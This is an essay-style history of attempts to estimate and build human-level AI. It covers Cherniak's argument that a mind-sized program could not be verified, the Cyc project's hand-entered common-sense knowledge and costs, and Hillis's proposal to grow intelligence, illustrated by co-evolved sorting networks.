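The programmers of a missile defence system could not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would be like, or which parts of their own network would survive an attack. They could not test the system under realistic conditions before a war, or repair it during one. Parnas thought that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field, and he mentioned programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to make them. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American the same year, also warned that reliable software for missile defence might be impossible.

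Most of these special problems would not affect a program for the mind. People could talk to it for as long as they liked and correct its mistakes. Cherniak recognised that it would be easier to test and that a failure would only embarrass the researchers, but he thought the basic difficulty of checking the program was much the same. His comparison therefore depends on Parnas's general account of software, and the specific objections to missile defence give it little support.

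Cherniak also cited studies that found about one bug for every 100 statements, even in properly tested software. For 10^9 statements, that implies 10 million bugs, or an average of one per element. If the bugs are scattered at random, about 63 per cent of the elements contain at least one. A team that fixed a thousand bugs a day would need 27 years to fix them all, and longer if its repairs introduced new ones. According to Cherniak, corrections are significantly more error-prone than the original code, and the rate of bugs often rises with program size.

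The studies date from the 1980s or earlier and concern ordinary software. They may not apply to a program that consists mostly of stored knowledge, because a wrong statement in it may do no more harm than one of the many false beliefs people hold.

### Why nobody could verify the program

Verifying a program means establishing that it gives only correct answers, always gives an answer, and doesn't take too long. A mathematical proof could settle the first two points, but Parnas had remarked that the programs he had seen proved correct in this way were all well under 500 lines. Even a thousandfold improvement would reach only half a million lines, one two-thousandth of Cherniak's total. The proof for a huge program would also be huge, and someone would have to check it.

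Testing every case is also impossible. A program branches wherever its next step depends on a condition, and the number of possible routes multiplies with each branch. Cherniak illustrated this kind of growth with a test of whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent. A computer using a truth table may have to check 2^138 combinations of true and false, about 3.5 × 10^41. Even if it had started at the Big Bang and checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, it would not have finished yet.

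Engineers usually make large programs manageable by dividing them into parts they can check separately. Cherniak thought this would have limited success with a mind, because beliefs depend on one another and one error can lead to many more. But he also noted that people don't draw every consequence of their beliefs and keep some beliefs apart from others, which stops errors from spreading. A program that did the same would be protected in the same way, so the interconnections may cause less trouble than he suggested.

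Cherniak also expected the program to be irregular. He leaned towards the view that the mind is a "kludge", a patchwork of special-purpose procedures, though he treated the question as open. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor wanted to explain the mind by a small set of elegant principles, as physicists explain motion. If they were right, checking the program would be more like checking a system of formal logic. Cherniak doubted that concepts such as "telephone" and "bachelor" follow regularities that would allow a much shorter description. By contrast, he thought the DNA that specifies the brain was far shorter than the mind's program.

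The mind's program would also have to use shortcuts. Methods that always give the right answer are often too slow, as with the 138 beliefs, so people use quick methods that sometimes fail. Testers have to judge whether such a method is right often enough on the problems that matter, so they need to know which problems those are and how often each will come up. The computer scientist Richard Karp, who studied shortcuts for much better-defined problems, asked how anyone could possibly know that in advance. Cherniak concluded that success had no clear definition for a mind.

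Cherniak argued that people could not fully understand or evaluate the program, but he said this did not prove that building it was impossible. Even if Martians handed over the correct program, or evolution had already produced it, we might be unable to establish that it was correct. He expected people to be able to understand some of its overall plan and its smaller separate parts. He thought neural networks would only make evaluation harder, and had already noticed that AI engineers were having more practical success while understanding less about how their software worked.

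Cherniak also left open the possibility that a program with a very different, simpler structure could produce the full range of human-level behaviour. His figure is therefore an estimate of the size of a complete model of a human mind, not a minimum size for human-level AI.

### How firm the estimate is

The size in bits depends heavily on what counts as one element. Medical researchers whom Cherniak cites estimated that internal medicine alone requires a million facts, ten times the number of entries in his whole encyclopedia. But each of their facts was only about ten words long, while one of his entries could include hundreds of facts. If a word takes six characters, including the space, the totals for 10 million elements are:

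| Size of one element | Size of the whole program |
| --- | --- |
| Ten words (480 bits) | 4.8 × 10^9 bits |
| 100 statements (32,000 bits) | 3.2 × 10^11 bits |
| 60 typed pages (a million bits) | 10^13 bits |

The totals range from about five times Turing's estimate to ten thousand times it. Counting real items would narrow this range only if people first agreed where one item ends and the next begins. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, Minsky (2005) describes a woman called Joan who hears a ring and picks up her phone. To follow this, a reader needs to know that the sound means someone wants to speak to her, that she must walk to the phone because it can't move to her, and how people begin and end a call. This knowledge could count as a single entry for "telephone", or as dozens of facts that also belong under "manners" and "furniture".

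The memories are a doubtful part of the count. Cherniak included them because he wanted a complete model of one person's mind. But nobody writes a person's memories, and a machine could be as capable as a person without seventy years of somebody's experiences. Twenty-year-olds have far fewer memories and are still intelligent. Without the memories, the remaining 900,000 elements, at 100 statements each, make 90 million lines, which a thousand programmers could write in nine years.

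People learn their vocabulary, general knowledge and chess positions, and a machine like Turing's child program might do the same. Cherniak's table describes an educated adult and does not estimate the length of the program that would do the learning.

Finally, people may be able to use a program they can't verify. Cherniak pointed out that people rely on calculators and operating systems despite their bugs, because they expect failures to be rare. He was less confident about a program for the mind, and asked whether it would be rational to depend on one as much as on a taxi driver. He had some evidence for caution, since MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections, was not among the handful of diagnostic programs in regular clinical use, even though it had been outperforming doctors for over a decade.

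But nobody has verified the taxi driver's mind either. Passengers accept a driving test and a record of safe journeys, and they could judge a machine on similar evidence. That evidence might reassure them less, because they know roughly how people fail and a machine might fail in ways they don't expect.

The difficulty of checking probably matters more while people are still writing the program. Programmers writing by hand usually have to find a fault before they can correct it. With 10 million faults, many of them affecting distant parts of the code, they might never get the program working well enough to use. Training can correct a fault that nobody has found, if the examples include cases where that fault makes the program do badly.

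## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

By the time Cherniak published his count in 1988, a team in Austin, Texas, had been typing in this kind of knowledge for more than three years. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had left Stanford in late 1984 to start Cyc, a project to write down what everyone knows about everyday life in a form a computer can reason with. Cyc has probably used more labour than any other attempt to build a general AI by hand.

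Lenat had already written two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. The Automated Mathematician began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for combining them. It rediscovered prime numbers, but it couldn't invent new rules of thumb and eventually stopped finding interesting concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could invent new rules, and Lenat won a war-game tournament in 1981 with a fleet it designed, but its discoveries eventually ran out too. Lenat concluded that a program that knows little learns little, and that people would have to supply a large stock of knowledge first.

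### The forecast

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to build a store of common-sense knowledge over the coming decade. They expected each addition to make the next one easier. A person entering a new fact could copy a similar one and change the details, and a larger store would more often contain a close match. The program could also draft new rules by analogy. If bacteria were already matched to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, it could turn a military rule about infiltrators into a medical one for someone to check.

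According to Cherniak, Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 300 programmer-years over a decade. It was to cover the knowledge in a one-volume desk encyclopedia of 30,000 articles. The team allowed about a day for a typical one-paragraph article, which comes to 150 person-years for all 30,000 at 200 working days a year. Another estimate attributed to Lenat, from 1986, is at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. The estimates may differ because they reflect different ideas of what would count as finished, but even the highest is only a third of the labour in Turing's calculation.

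All this depended on later articles needing less work. At first each article needed dozens of new frames, which are records of single concepts with slots for their properties. The team expected that after a few thousand articles, they would need only about one new frame for every ten articles.

### From one fact to a conclusion

The team soon replaced frames with assertions, which are statements in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example that people love their children:

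(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, for every x and y, if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y. Suppose someone asks whether a person who sees his or her daughter take her first step is smiling. Nobody is likely to have entered the answer, but a program can derive it from this assertion and five others:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
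2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines this assumption with the assertions until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print the steps as an explanation of its answer.

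Each assertion also belongs to one or more contexts, which the team calls microtheories. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The context for this rule assumes, among other things, that the people can see and that there is enough light. Another context, for total darkness, contains the rule that you can't see anything, which would contradict the first rule if both were in a single list.

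Suppose the program has to decide whether Ann can see Ben's nose while they talk in an office. If the office context already assumes working eyes and adequate light, the program can import the rule "you can see people's noses" unchanged and answer yes. If the lights have failed, the context no longer assumes adequate light, so the program has to add that condition to the rule, making it "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses". The condition is false, so the answer no longer follows. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts of this kind.

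### Why the work did not taper off

Nearly every assertion in Cyc is true only by default. Some parents don't love their children, and a person whose face is numb from the dentist may be happy without smiling. People have to enter such exceptions for the program to allow for them, and exceptions have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus mention that teachers mostly have sedentary jobs, that gym teachers don't, and that a gym teacher recovering from an injury may sit all day.

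When arguments conflict, the program usually follows the more specific one. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, then Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. In reality most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so entering this example as written would let a false rule override a true one.

A long chain of such rules can also go wrong even when each rule is nearly always right. If the six assertions about the smiling parent each hold 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all six hold together only 74 per cent of the time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and if each step were 99 per cent reliable, only about 37 per cent of those arguments would hold at every step. Exceptions and opposing arguments can catch some of the errors, but only if somebody has entered them.

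The other reason was that encyclopedia articles turned out to be the wrong source. By the late 1980s the team had decided to encode what encyclopedia writers take for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and if "head" becomes "roof", they know that it refers to the barn. From one such sentence, a Cyc employee, called an ontologist, would extract the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The ontologist would then add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life, doesn't share it with another horse, and has it at the top of the neck. Most sentences rely on unstated facts like these, so there is no obvious end to the assertions that could be added. This fits Dreyfus's view that nobody could finish listing the relevant facts.

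Generalising greatly reduced the number of rules Cyc needed. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. The ontologists instead gave the program the biological classification of species and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. But this works only where the world is regular, as biological classification is, and someone still has to judge how far each generalisation holds. For example, different horses don't share a leg, and different physical objects generally don't share physical parts, but they may well share an owner or a price.

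The code that does the reasoning grew as well. A general procedure for drawing conclusions from CycL was far too slow, so the team wrote special-purpose modules. One looks up chains of location, so it can find in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. There were 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When a new application ran too slowly, the team often had to ask human experts how they reached the answer so quickly and then write another module. Lenat and Marcus add that the general procedure had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades, before the team turned it off around 2013.

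### What it had cost by the 2020s

In 1995 Lenat reported about a million hand-written assertions and 100 person-years of work. Lenat and Marcus put the totals in 2023 at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. The work had taken nearly seven times the forecast 300 programmer-years, and four decades instead of one.

These figures come from the builders, but the labour figure is consistent with their description of a 50-person project lasting four decades. The number of assertions is less certain. Lenat's column on Cognitive World mentions 15 million things, while *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary from 2023, gives more than 25 million rules. Lenat called the exact number a red herring. With a thousand occupations in the system, one general rule that different occupations rarely overlap can replace up to a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", so a larger count may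 only mean that the rules were written less generally.

*Cyc*, Liu's long and critical history of the project, puts its cost at $200 million and its size at 30 million rules. The history relies on scattered public statements, so the cost is an outsider's estimate. It works out to $100,000 per person-year, which is plausible for skilled staff. At that rate, an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The cost may have fallen because the growing knowledge base made new assertions easier to enter, as Lenat had predicted. It may also have fallen because Cyc's staff had moved on to business rules, which customers had already written down.

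People probably did not write all 30 million assertions one at a time with much care. At 2,000 hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or eight minutes per assertion. But the team estimated that writing, debugging and testing a single rule took about 80 minutes, and at that rate 30 million would take 20,000 person-years. Perhaps most assertions are much simpler than the rules the team had in mind, or software produced many of them in bulk for people to approve.

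At 320 bits each, 30 million assertions take up about 10^10 bits, ten times Turing's estimate for playing the imitation game. Thirty million is only 3 per cent of the billion statements that Cherniak imagined.

### Learning by reading

Lenat planned for people to enter only the first million assertions, to "prime the pump", after which he expected the program to begin learning for itself in the mid-1990s. He thought that programs failed to learn from text because they lacked the knowledge to understand it. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics could not resolve such cases, although language models trained on text now handle most of them.

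The team entered its million, but the expected date kept moving:

| Year | Assertions entered | What the team expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 1 million | Enough knowledge for learning by 1995 |
| 1991 | Not given | Break-even at 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, after a rewrite in a new language | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, as much as a typical person knows |

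MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use. Lenat said that most of what remained to be added was specialised knowledge for fields such as finance and oncology. He did not claim that Cyc had begun reading through the world's libraries.

The best evidence that Cyc never became able to learn by reading comes from Lenat's last paper. Lenat and Marcus say that people wrote Cyc's tens of millions of assertions by hand, with some help from software, and checked each one before entering it. They concede that Cyc often did not understand ordinary language well enough. They even suggest that Cyc might do better starting from a language model's faulty translation of an English sentence than translating it unaided, and a program that could learn by reading would not need that help.

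### Did the method fail, or only the project?

The simplest explanation is that hand-entered knowledge doesn't scale. The builders got several times the labour they had asked for and passed their original target many times over, but the program still didn't learn by itself. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but thinks it showed that capturing the world requires more than logic. Liu goes further and concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never reach it.

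Cyc's defenders can answer that the project was too small. In 1989 the team guessed that its first million assertions covered 0.1 per cent of common sense, and that the program would need 10 to 50 per cent before it could learn on its own. This implies a billion assertions in all, the same as Cherniak's total, and 100 to 500 million before learning could start. Cyc stopped far short of that, so nobody knows what would have happened beyond it. But the guess conflicts with the plan to start learning after a million assertions, and a threshold is hard to test if it moves each time the builders approach it.

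Spending more on staff might not have helped, either. Lenat and Marcus report that Cycorp, which took over the project at the end of 1994, tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell, because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer. A better-run organisation might have made larger teams work.

Commercial pressure may also have diverted the work from its goal. Cycorp depended on contracts, at first partly from the military and later from businesses. The customers whose uses are public mostly wanted ordinary expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) or help combining databases. Such work paid the staff but did not necessarily bring the program closer to learning.

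Outsiders could learn little about how well Cyc worked. Cycorp released part of it as OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, and a version for researchers closed about two years later. The full system never took part in public benchmarks, and Wolfram never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Secrecy may well have hidden useful abilities and kept others from improving them, but it doesn't explain the lack of a breakthrough well, because Cyc's builders had full access and good reason to announce one.

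Cyc was one project following one founder's plan, so its results can't prove that writing common sense by hand is impossible. At its average of 15,000 assertions per person-year, writing 100 to 500 million assertions would take about 7,000 to 33,000 person-years and cost roughly $0.7 to 3.3 billion. Large companies and governments could afford that. It is less certain that the program would then start learning, and Cyc gives little reason to expect it to.

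### Hanson's defence

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in a 2008 blog post, "I Heart CYC". He thought Lenat had drawn a reasonable lesson from Eurisko, that people would have to code knowledge by hand until systems had enough to ask questions, read and learn for themselves. Hanson blamed earlier AI researchers for starting each project from scratch instead of working together on larger shared stores of knowledge.

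The post was part of a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who admired Eurisko but thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's time. Yudkowsky expected an AI's architecture, the general design that lets it learn and reason, to matter most. He thought a fairly small program with a good enough architecture could acquire the content itself. If so, one team with a few new insights might pull far ahead of the rest. If Hanson was right, progress would come from accumulating a lot of content, and companies would build systems for different fields and trade the parts. Neither tied his view to a number of bits, which made the disagreement hard to settle.

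Hanson argues that a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge and that people must enter the first large part of it by hand. The first claim has held up well, but the second has not, because language models get their knowledge from training on text and store it in their parameters. Their hand-written code is small, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but they need enormous amounts of data to become useful.

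### Combining Cyc with language models

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, doesn't expect anyone to replace them with Cyc. But in his obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he insists that the job of getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done". His paper with Lenat proposes that the two kinds of system work together. Cyc could look for arguments against a model's answers and reject the false answers. It could also generate millions or billions of statements for models to train on, including facts so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.

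In the other direction, a language model could translate English into CycL and do much of the ontologists' typing. Lenat and Marcus tried this by asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first glance, but in the formula the date touched the object, and "you" was missing. Newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

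Lenat and Marcus's most practical example uses statistics instead of a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had many unreliable correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation, for instance from a mutation through a protein to early bone loss. Such a chain often implied something else that the researchers could look up in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the explanations were correct.

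*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* adds two abilities to their list of 16 that a trustworthy AI should have. It also argues that language models don't reason reliably, but it criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex and proposes another kind of commonsense reasoning program. That program doesn't use Cyc's 30 million assertions. If a language model supplies the assertions instead, most of the program's knowledge will come from training, and people will write the logical language and the rules of inference and check what the model produces.

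## Hillis's proposal that intelligence could be grown without being understood

While Cyc's staff were typing in common-sense knowledge, the computer designer Danny Hillis considered growing a mind instead of writing one. His company, Thinking Machines, built the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors working at once. He set out the idea in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988). The essay appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of Daedalus in which many contributors discussed the revival of neural networks.

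Hillis calls a behaviour emergent if the whole system seems more organised than its parts. Ice crystals and whirlpools, for example, result from the fairly simple rules that govern water molecules, though few people would guess this from reading the rules. The definition doesn't depend on how a system came about, so a snowflake counts even though nothing trained or evolved it.

If thought arose from neurons in the same way, engineers could connect enough artificial neurons and wait for the network to start thinking. Hillis found this idea seductive because engineers would not first have to understand intelligence, which is difficult and probably a long way off. But he thought the idea was no help in that form, since it gives no guidance on how to build the network and no reason to expect it to work.

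Hillis himself hoped that a little understanding could achieve a lot. Physicists can reproduce the eddies in a flowing liquid without calculating the forces between its molecules. They simulate identical particles that all move at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulated fluid still forms whirlpools and turbulence because the simple rules conserve energy and the number of particles. Hillis added that the physicists who designed this model knew a lot about fluids, and so knew which features of real molecules they could leave out.

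### What the designer must still supply

The designer of a grown mind would first have to know how large to make it. Hillis suggested measuring, in bits, the knowledge a typical person acquires, and gave several ways to estimate it. The number of synapses, about 10^15, sets an upper limit. Vocabulary tests and the game of twenty questions set lower limits. Skilled players need nearly all twenty questions to identify an object, so they must share a stock of about 2^20, or a million, possible objects.

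He also multiplied the rate of learning by the time available. In experiments with random syllables, people memorise at most about one item a second, and he assumed that an item holds less than 100 bits. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know this much at the age of twenty:

20 years × 365 days × 57,600 seconds × 100 bits = 4.2 × 10^10 bits

Hillis knew of no evidence that people can commit more than a few bits a second to long-term memory, so he estimated that the mind would need 10^9 bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. That is 2.4 bits a second over the twenty years. The mind would learn these bits, so nobody would have to write them. Turing had also chosen 10^9 bits for the imitation game.

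The designer would also need a fast enough machine. Hillis guessed that a mind uses large parts of its knowledge several times a second. If the 10^9 bits take up ten times as much room in practice, the machine has to read about 10^11 bits a second. Ordinary computers of the time could read between 10^6 and 10^8 bits a second, while the Connection Machine could read about 10^11. Hillis admitted that this match was not entirely a coincidence. He also admitted that most measurements, such as how long people take to recall an item from a list, favoured the view that the brain works through its knowledge one item at a time.

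Hillis was less sure how much sight, hearing and movement the mind would need. Biologists' knowledge of how the nervous system evolved suggested that intelligence is a refinement of the link between the senses and the muscles. He suspected that intelligence needs far more sensory and motor equipment to evolve than to keep working, and that the crude sensors and motors of 1988 might be enough.

Finally, the designer would have to understand some of the principles involved, though not all the details. Hillis hoped to learn these principles from experiments with artificial systems, from biology and from theory.

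### The songs and the apes

Hillis used a parable to explain how symbolic thought might emerge, and asked readers to take it as a story, not a theory. Two and a half million years ago, apes liked to imitate one another's sounds. Some sequences of sounds, or "songs", were catchier than others, so the apes repeated them more often. The songs competed for singers, combined, and evolved. At first the songs didn't benefit the apes. Then some became associated with particular moods or activities, so an ape that paid attention could tell that another had found food or was about to attack. Apes that remembered and understood songs better now had an advantage, and their descendants evolved larger brains. In the parable, the songs became human knowledge and ways of thinking, and the apes became the bodies and brains that carry them.

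Hillis compared this to the physicist Freeman Dyson's theory that life began as drops of oil with a chemical metabolism and that DNA later infected them as a parasite. He thought choosing between emergence and symbolic reasoning made as little sense as choosing between metabolism and genes. An emergent system would correspond to the ape, and symbolic reasoning, of the kind Cyc's builders wrote as logical statements, would run on top of it.

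The artificial ape would have no songs of its own, so people would have to "inoculate" it with human knowledge, much as they teach a child, and it might pick up bad ideas as well as good ones. The proposal resembles Turing's child machine, except that Turing expected programmers to write the child's mind and Hillis hoped to grow it. Hillis called the result a human intelligence living in an artificial mind, and admitted that he was driven "more by hope than by the probability of success".

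### Evolving a sorting network

The essay mentions that Hillis had been evolving programs that sort numbers, and two years later he published the experiment in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). The programs were sorting networks, which are fixed lists of instructions such as "compare the numbers in positions 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". To sort three numbers, it is enough to do this for positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The aim is to sort a given quantity of numbers with as few comparisons as possible.

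Sorting networks are easy to test. If a network correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, it will sort any numbers at all. With 16 inputs, that means 65,536 tests instead of one for each of the 21 trillion possible orderings. People had worked on the 16-input problem since at least 1962, and more than once they believed they had reached the limit:

| Found by | Year | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
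| Bose and Nelson | 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth | 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro | 1969 | 62 |
| Green | 1969 | 60 |
| Simulated evolution with random tests | By 1990 | 65 |
| Simulated evolution with evolving tests | By 1990 | 61 |

Hillis used a population of 65,536 networks. Each had 15 pairs of "chromosomes", and each chromosome listed four comparisons. The network included a comparison once if the two chromosomes of a pair agreed on it, and included both versions if they differed, so it could have between 60 and 120 comparisons. Hillis chose 60 as the minimum to match Green's record. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so he gave these to the whole population at the start and filled in the rest at random.

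In each generation, the computer did the following:

1. It tried each network on a random sample of test cases and scored it by the proportion it sorted correctly.
2. It removed the worse half of the population.
3. It paired survivors that were close together on a grid and spliced parts of their chromosomes to make offspring.
4. It changed about one site in a thousand at random.

The best network from runs of up to 5,000 generations needed 65 comparisons. These runs tended to get stuck because a fairly good network would spread until its relatives filled a region of the grid, and improving it further required changes that first made it worse. Most of the tests had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished good networks from better ones.

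Hillis then let the tests evolve too, by adding a second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test cases. He scored each parasite by how many of its cases the network at the same place on the grid got wrong. When one kind of network became common, parasites evolved to exploit its weaknesses, and it lost its advantage. The populations kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network they produced needed 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

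Hillis reported that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he didn't say how many runs he had made. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits him with the first use of co-evolution in evolutionary computing, but complains that the paper has no tables or graphs comparing the methods and that its judgements seem to be based on intuition. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the gain from 65 to 61 came from the parasites and how much from luck or longer runs.

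### From sorting numbers to a mind

The experiment shows that a search can produce a good program that nobody specified. Hillis wrote that he didn't understand in detail how the sorting programs worked, and that he would have had very little idea what to fix if the simulation had failed. In an interview with Web of Stories, he recalled that he could see every line of the programs, and that they were much more efficient than any he could have written. But people had supplied more than half of the comparisons in the starting population, and the program Green designed by hand was still slightly better.

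A network of 61 comparisons takes only 488 bits to write down, because each comparison involves two of 16 positions and each position takes four bits. Hillis's estimate for a mind is about two million times that. A mind is also much harder to score. The computer could check a network in a moment and give partial credit, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable test of human-level behaviour. A run of 5,000 generations involves scoring about 330 million networks, and if each needed a five-minute conversation with a judge, the judging would take more than 3,000 years.

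Later computer searches matched Green's result. *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks* (2018) mentions other 16-input networks with 60 comparisons found this way. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) credits evolutionary methods with many of the recent advances in the field. It also calls the problem "highly deceptive", because a search may have to go through longer networks, or ones that sort fewer inputs, to reach a better one.

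Sorting networks remain hard to improve. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to beat the record of 180 comparisons for 31 inputs. It wrote evolutionary searches that started from the record network, kept the first few layers and altered the rest. In less than three hours, at a cost of $7.59, it produced a network that passed all 2.1 billion tests but only matched the record.

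Outside such problems, evolving programs has had less success. Toffoli finds in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that genetic algorithms have played only a modest part in science and engineering. Today's leading AI systems come mainly from training, which adjusts the weights of one network instead of breeding new programs from a large population.

### Could intelligence arise only this way?

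In 1988 Hillis thought researchers might be able to recreate symbolic thought directly, without the emergent system beneath it. Later, in a conversation on Edge, he said he was convinced that standard engineering would not work very well for designing a brain, and named evolution as the alternative.

The claim that human-level AI can arise only through training or evolution is much stronger. Evolution produced human intelligence, which shows that an emergent process is sufficient but not that one is necessary. Simulated evolution and deliberate design both worked for 16-input sorting. The stronger claim needs a further argument, and there are three main candidates.

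Dreyfus thought that people could not write down much of their everyday know-how. If human-level behaviour requires this know-how, and programmers can put into a program only what somebody can state, then the know-how has to come from training or evolution. The neuroscientists George Reeke and Gerald Edelman made a related argument in Daedalus. AI programmers usually decide in advance which categories and symbols a program will manipulate, but Reeke and Edelman thought that finding those categories was the part that takes intelligence. They proposed that a system should form its own categories by a process like natural selection.

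The argument is weakest in assuming that programmers can use only knowledge that somebody can already state, because they can also discover things. Green, for example, designed a network that nobody had previously known, even as an unspoken skill. Linguists have written down a good deal of the grammar that most people use but can't state. A machine may also do a job without the know-how people use. Still, nobody has shown that people could state everything a human-level program needs, and Cyc's history suggests that even the parts they can state take a very long time to write down. The argument gives a good reason to prefer training, but doesn't show that writing the program by hand is impossible.

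The argument that a human-level program is too long to write by hand depends on a minimum length for any such program and a limit on how much people can write. The limit is easier to estimate. At 320 bits a line, a thousand programmers who each finish 10,000 lines a year would need 31 years to write 10^11 bits, the top of Hillis's range. One programmer could write the bottom of the range, 10^7 bits or about 31,000 lines, in just over three years. But if a program had to specify all of the brain's 10^15 synapses at eight bits each, the thousand programmers would need 2.5 million years.

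These figures estimate how much a human brain stores or could store. They aren't minimums, because a different program might need far less. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so a proof that every human-level program is too long seems unlikely. A team can also use software to write code, so it isn't limited to what its members can type. The argument remains open, and would be stronger if most of what people store turned out to be necessary.

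**No mind can understand itself.** Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, calls this possibility the "complexity conundrum". As an argument that people can't design a human-level AI, it has four premises:

1. Higher intelligence requires a more complex brain or program.
2. The complexity that a mind can understand is always lower than the complexity of the system that supports it.
3. A human-level AI must be about as complex as a human brain.
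4. People can design only what they understand.

Gros describes the first premise as only a working hypothesis and the whole question as "handwaving". He suggests that the conundrum may partly explain why neuroscience and AI had made so little progress on the overall design of a mind. He allows that human-level AI may still be possible, because people could fall back on evolutionary algorithms or on copying the brain piece by piece, if that is feasible. He adds that the conundrum would rule out a runaway process in which AI systems keep designing better ones, since it would presumably apply to them too.

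The historian George Dyson makes a similar claim, that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. bobmorris.biz's *George Dyson on three laws of artificial intelligence* quotes this law from the book *Possible Minds*. Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes* has an earlier version, which Dyson follows with Turing's suggested path to AI. Another of Dyson's laws states that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. Von Neumann suggested something similar about the visual brain, but only as a possibility.

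Establishing the maxim would require evidence about every possible intelligent system, and the quoted passages offer none. The argument's second premise is also doubtful, because understanding a system doesn't require keeping every part of it in mind. The Connection Machine has 65,536 processors, but someone who understands one of them and the plan that connects them understands most of the machine. Gros himself thinks that a few hundred principles may be enough for a basic understanding of the brain, with the rest arising through self-organisation. If he is right, the brain may be simple enough for people to understand.

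The fourth premise fails if "people" means one person. A team can build an airliner or an operating system that no member fully understands, as long as each member understands one part and how it connects to its neighbours. The team also has drawings, notes and computers, so its capacity isn't limited to that of one brain. Dividing the work this way is less effective if a mind doesn't divide into parts with few connections between them, as Cherniak feared. Nobody has shown whether a human-level program must be this interconnected.

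### Papert, Schwartz and McCarthy

Hillis's contemporaries objected on several grounds. In *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988), from the same issue, Seymour Papert criticised both the neural network researchers and the programmers for looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence. He wrote that how life began doesn't explain how tigers got their stripes. Similarly, a mechanism shared by all mental abilities may explain very little about any particular one.

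His example was a small network that learned to tell whether two binary digits were different. Nobody programmed it to do this, but it needed 2,232 rounds of training for a task with four possible inputs. Learning to recognize only one-zero, or only zero-one, would have been much easier than learning both in the same network. Papert and Minsky had proved that for some networks the extra work of combining tasks can be arbitrarily large. He warned that the new networks had solved only toy problems, and that researchers had no theory showing that larger networks would do as well.

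He seems to have been wrong about scaling, at least for the networks that came later. Today's language models learn translation, programming and conversation through one general training method. But he was right that knowing how a network learned doesn't explain how it does any particular task, and Hillis was willing to go without that explanation.

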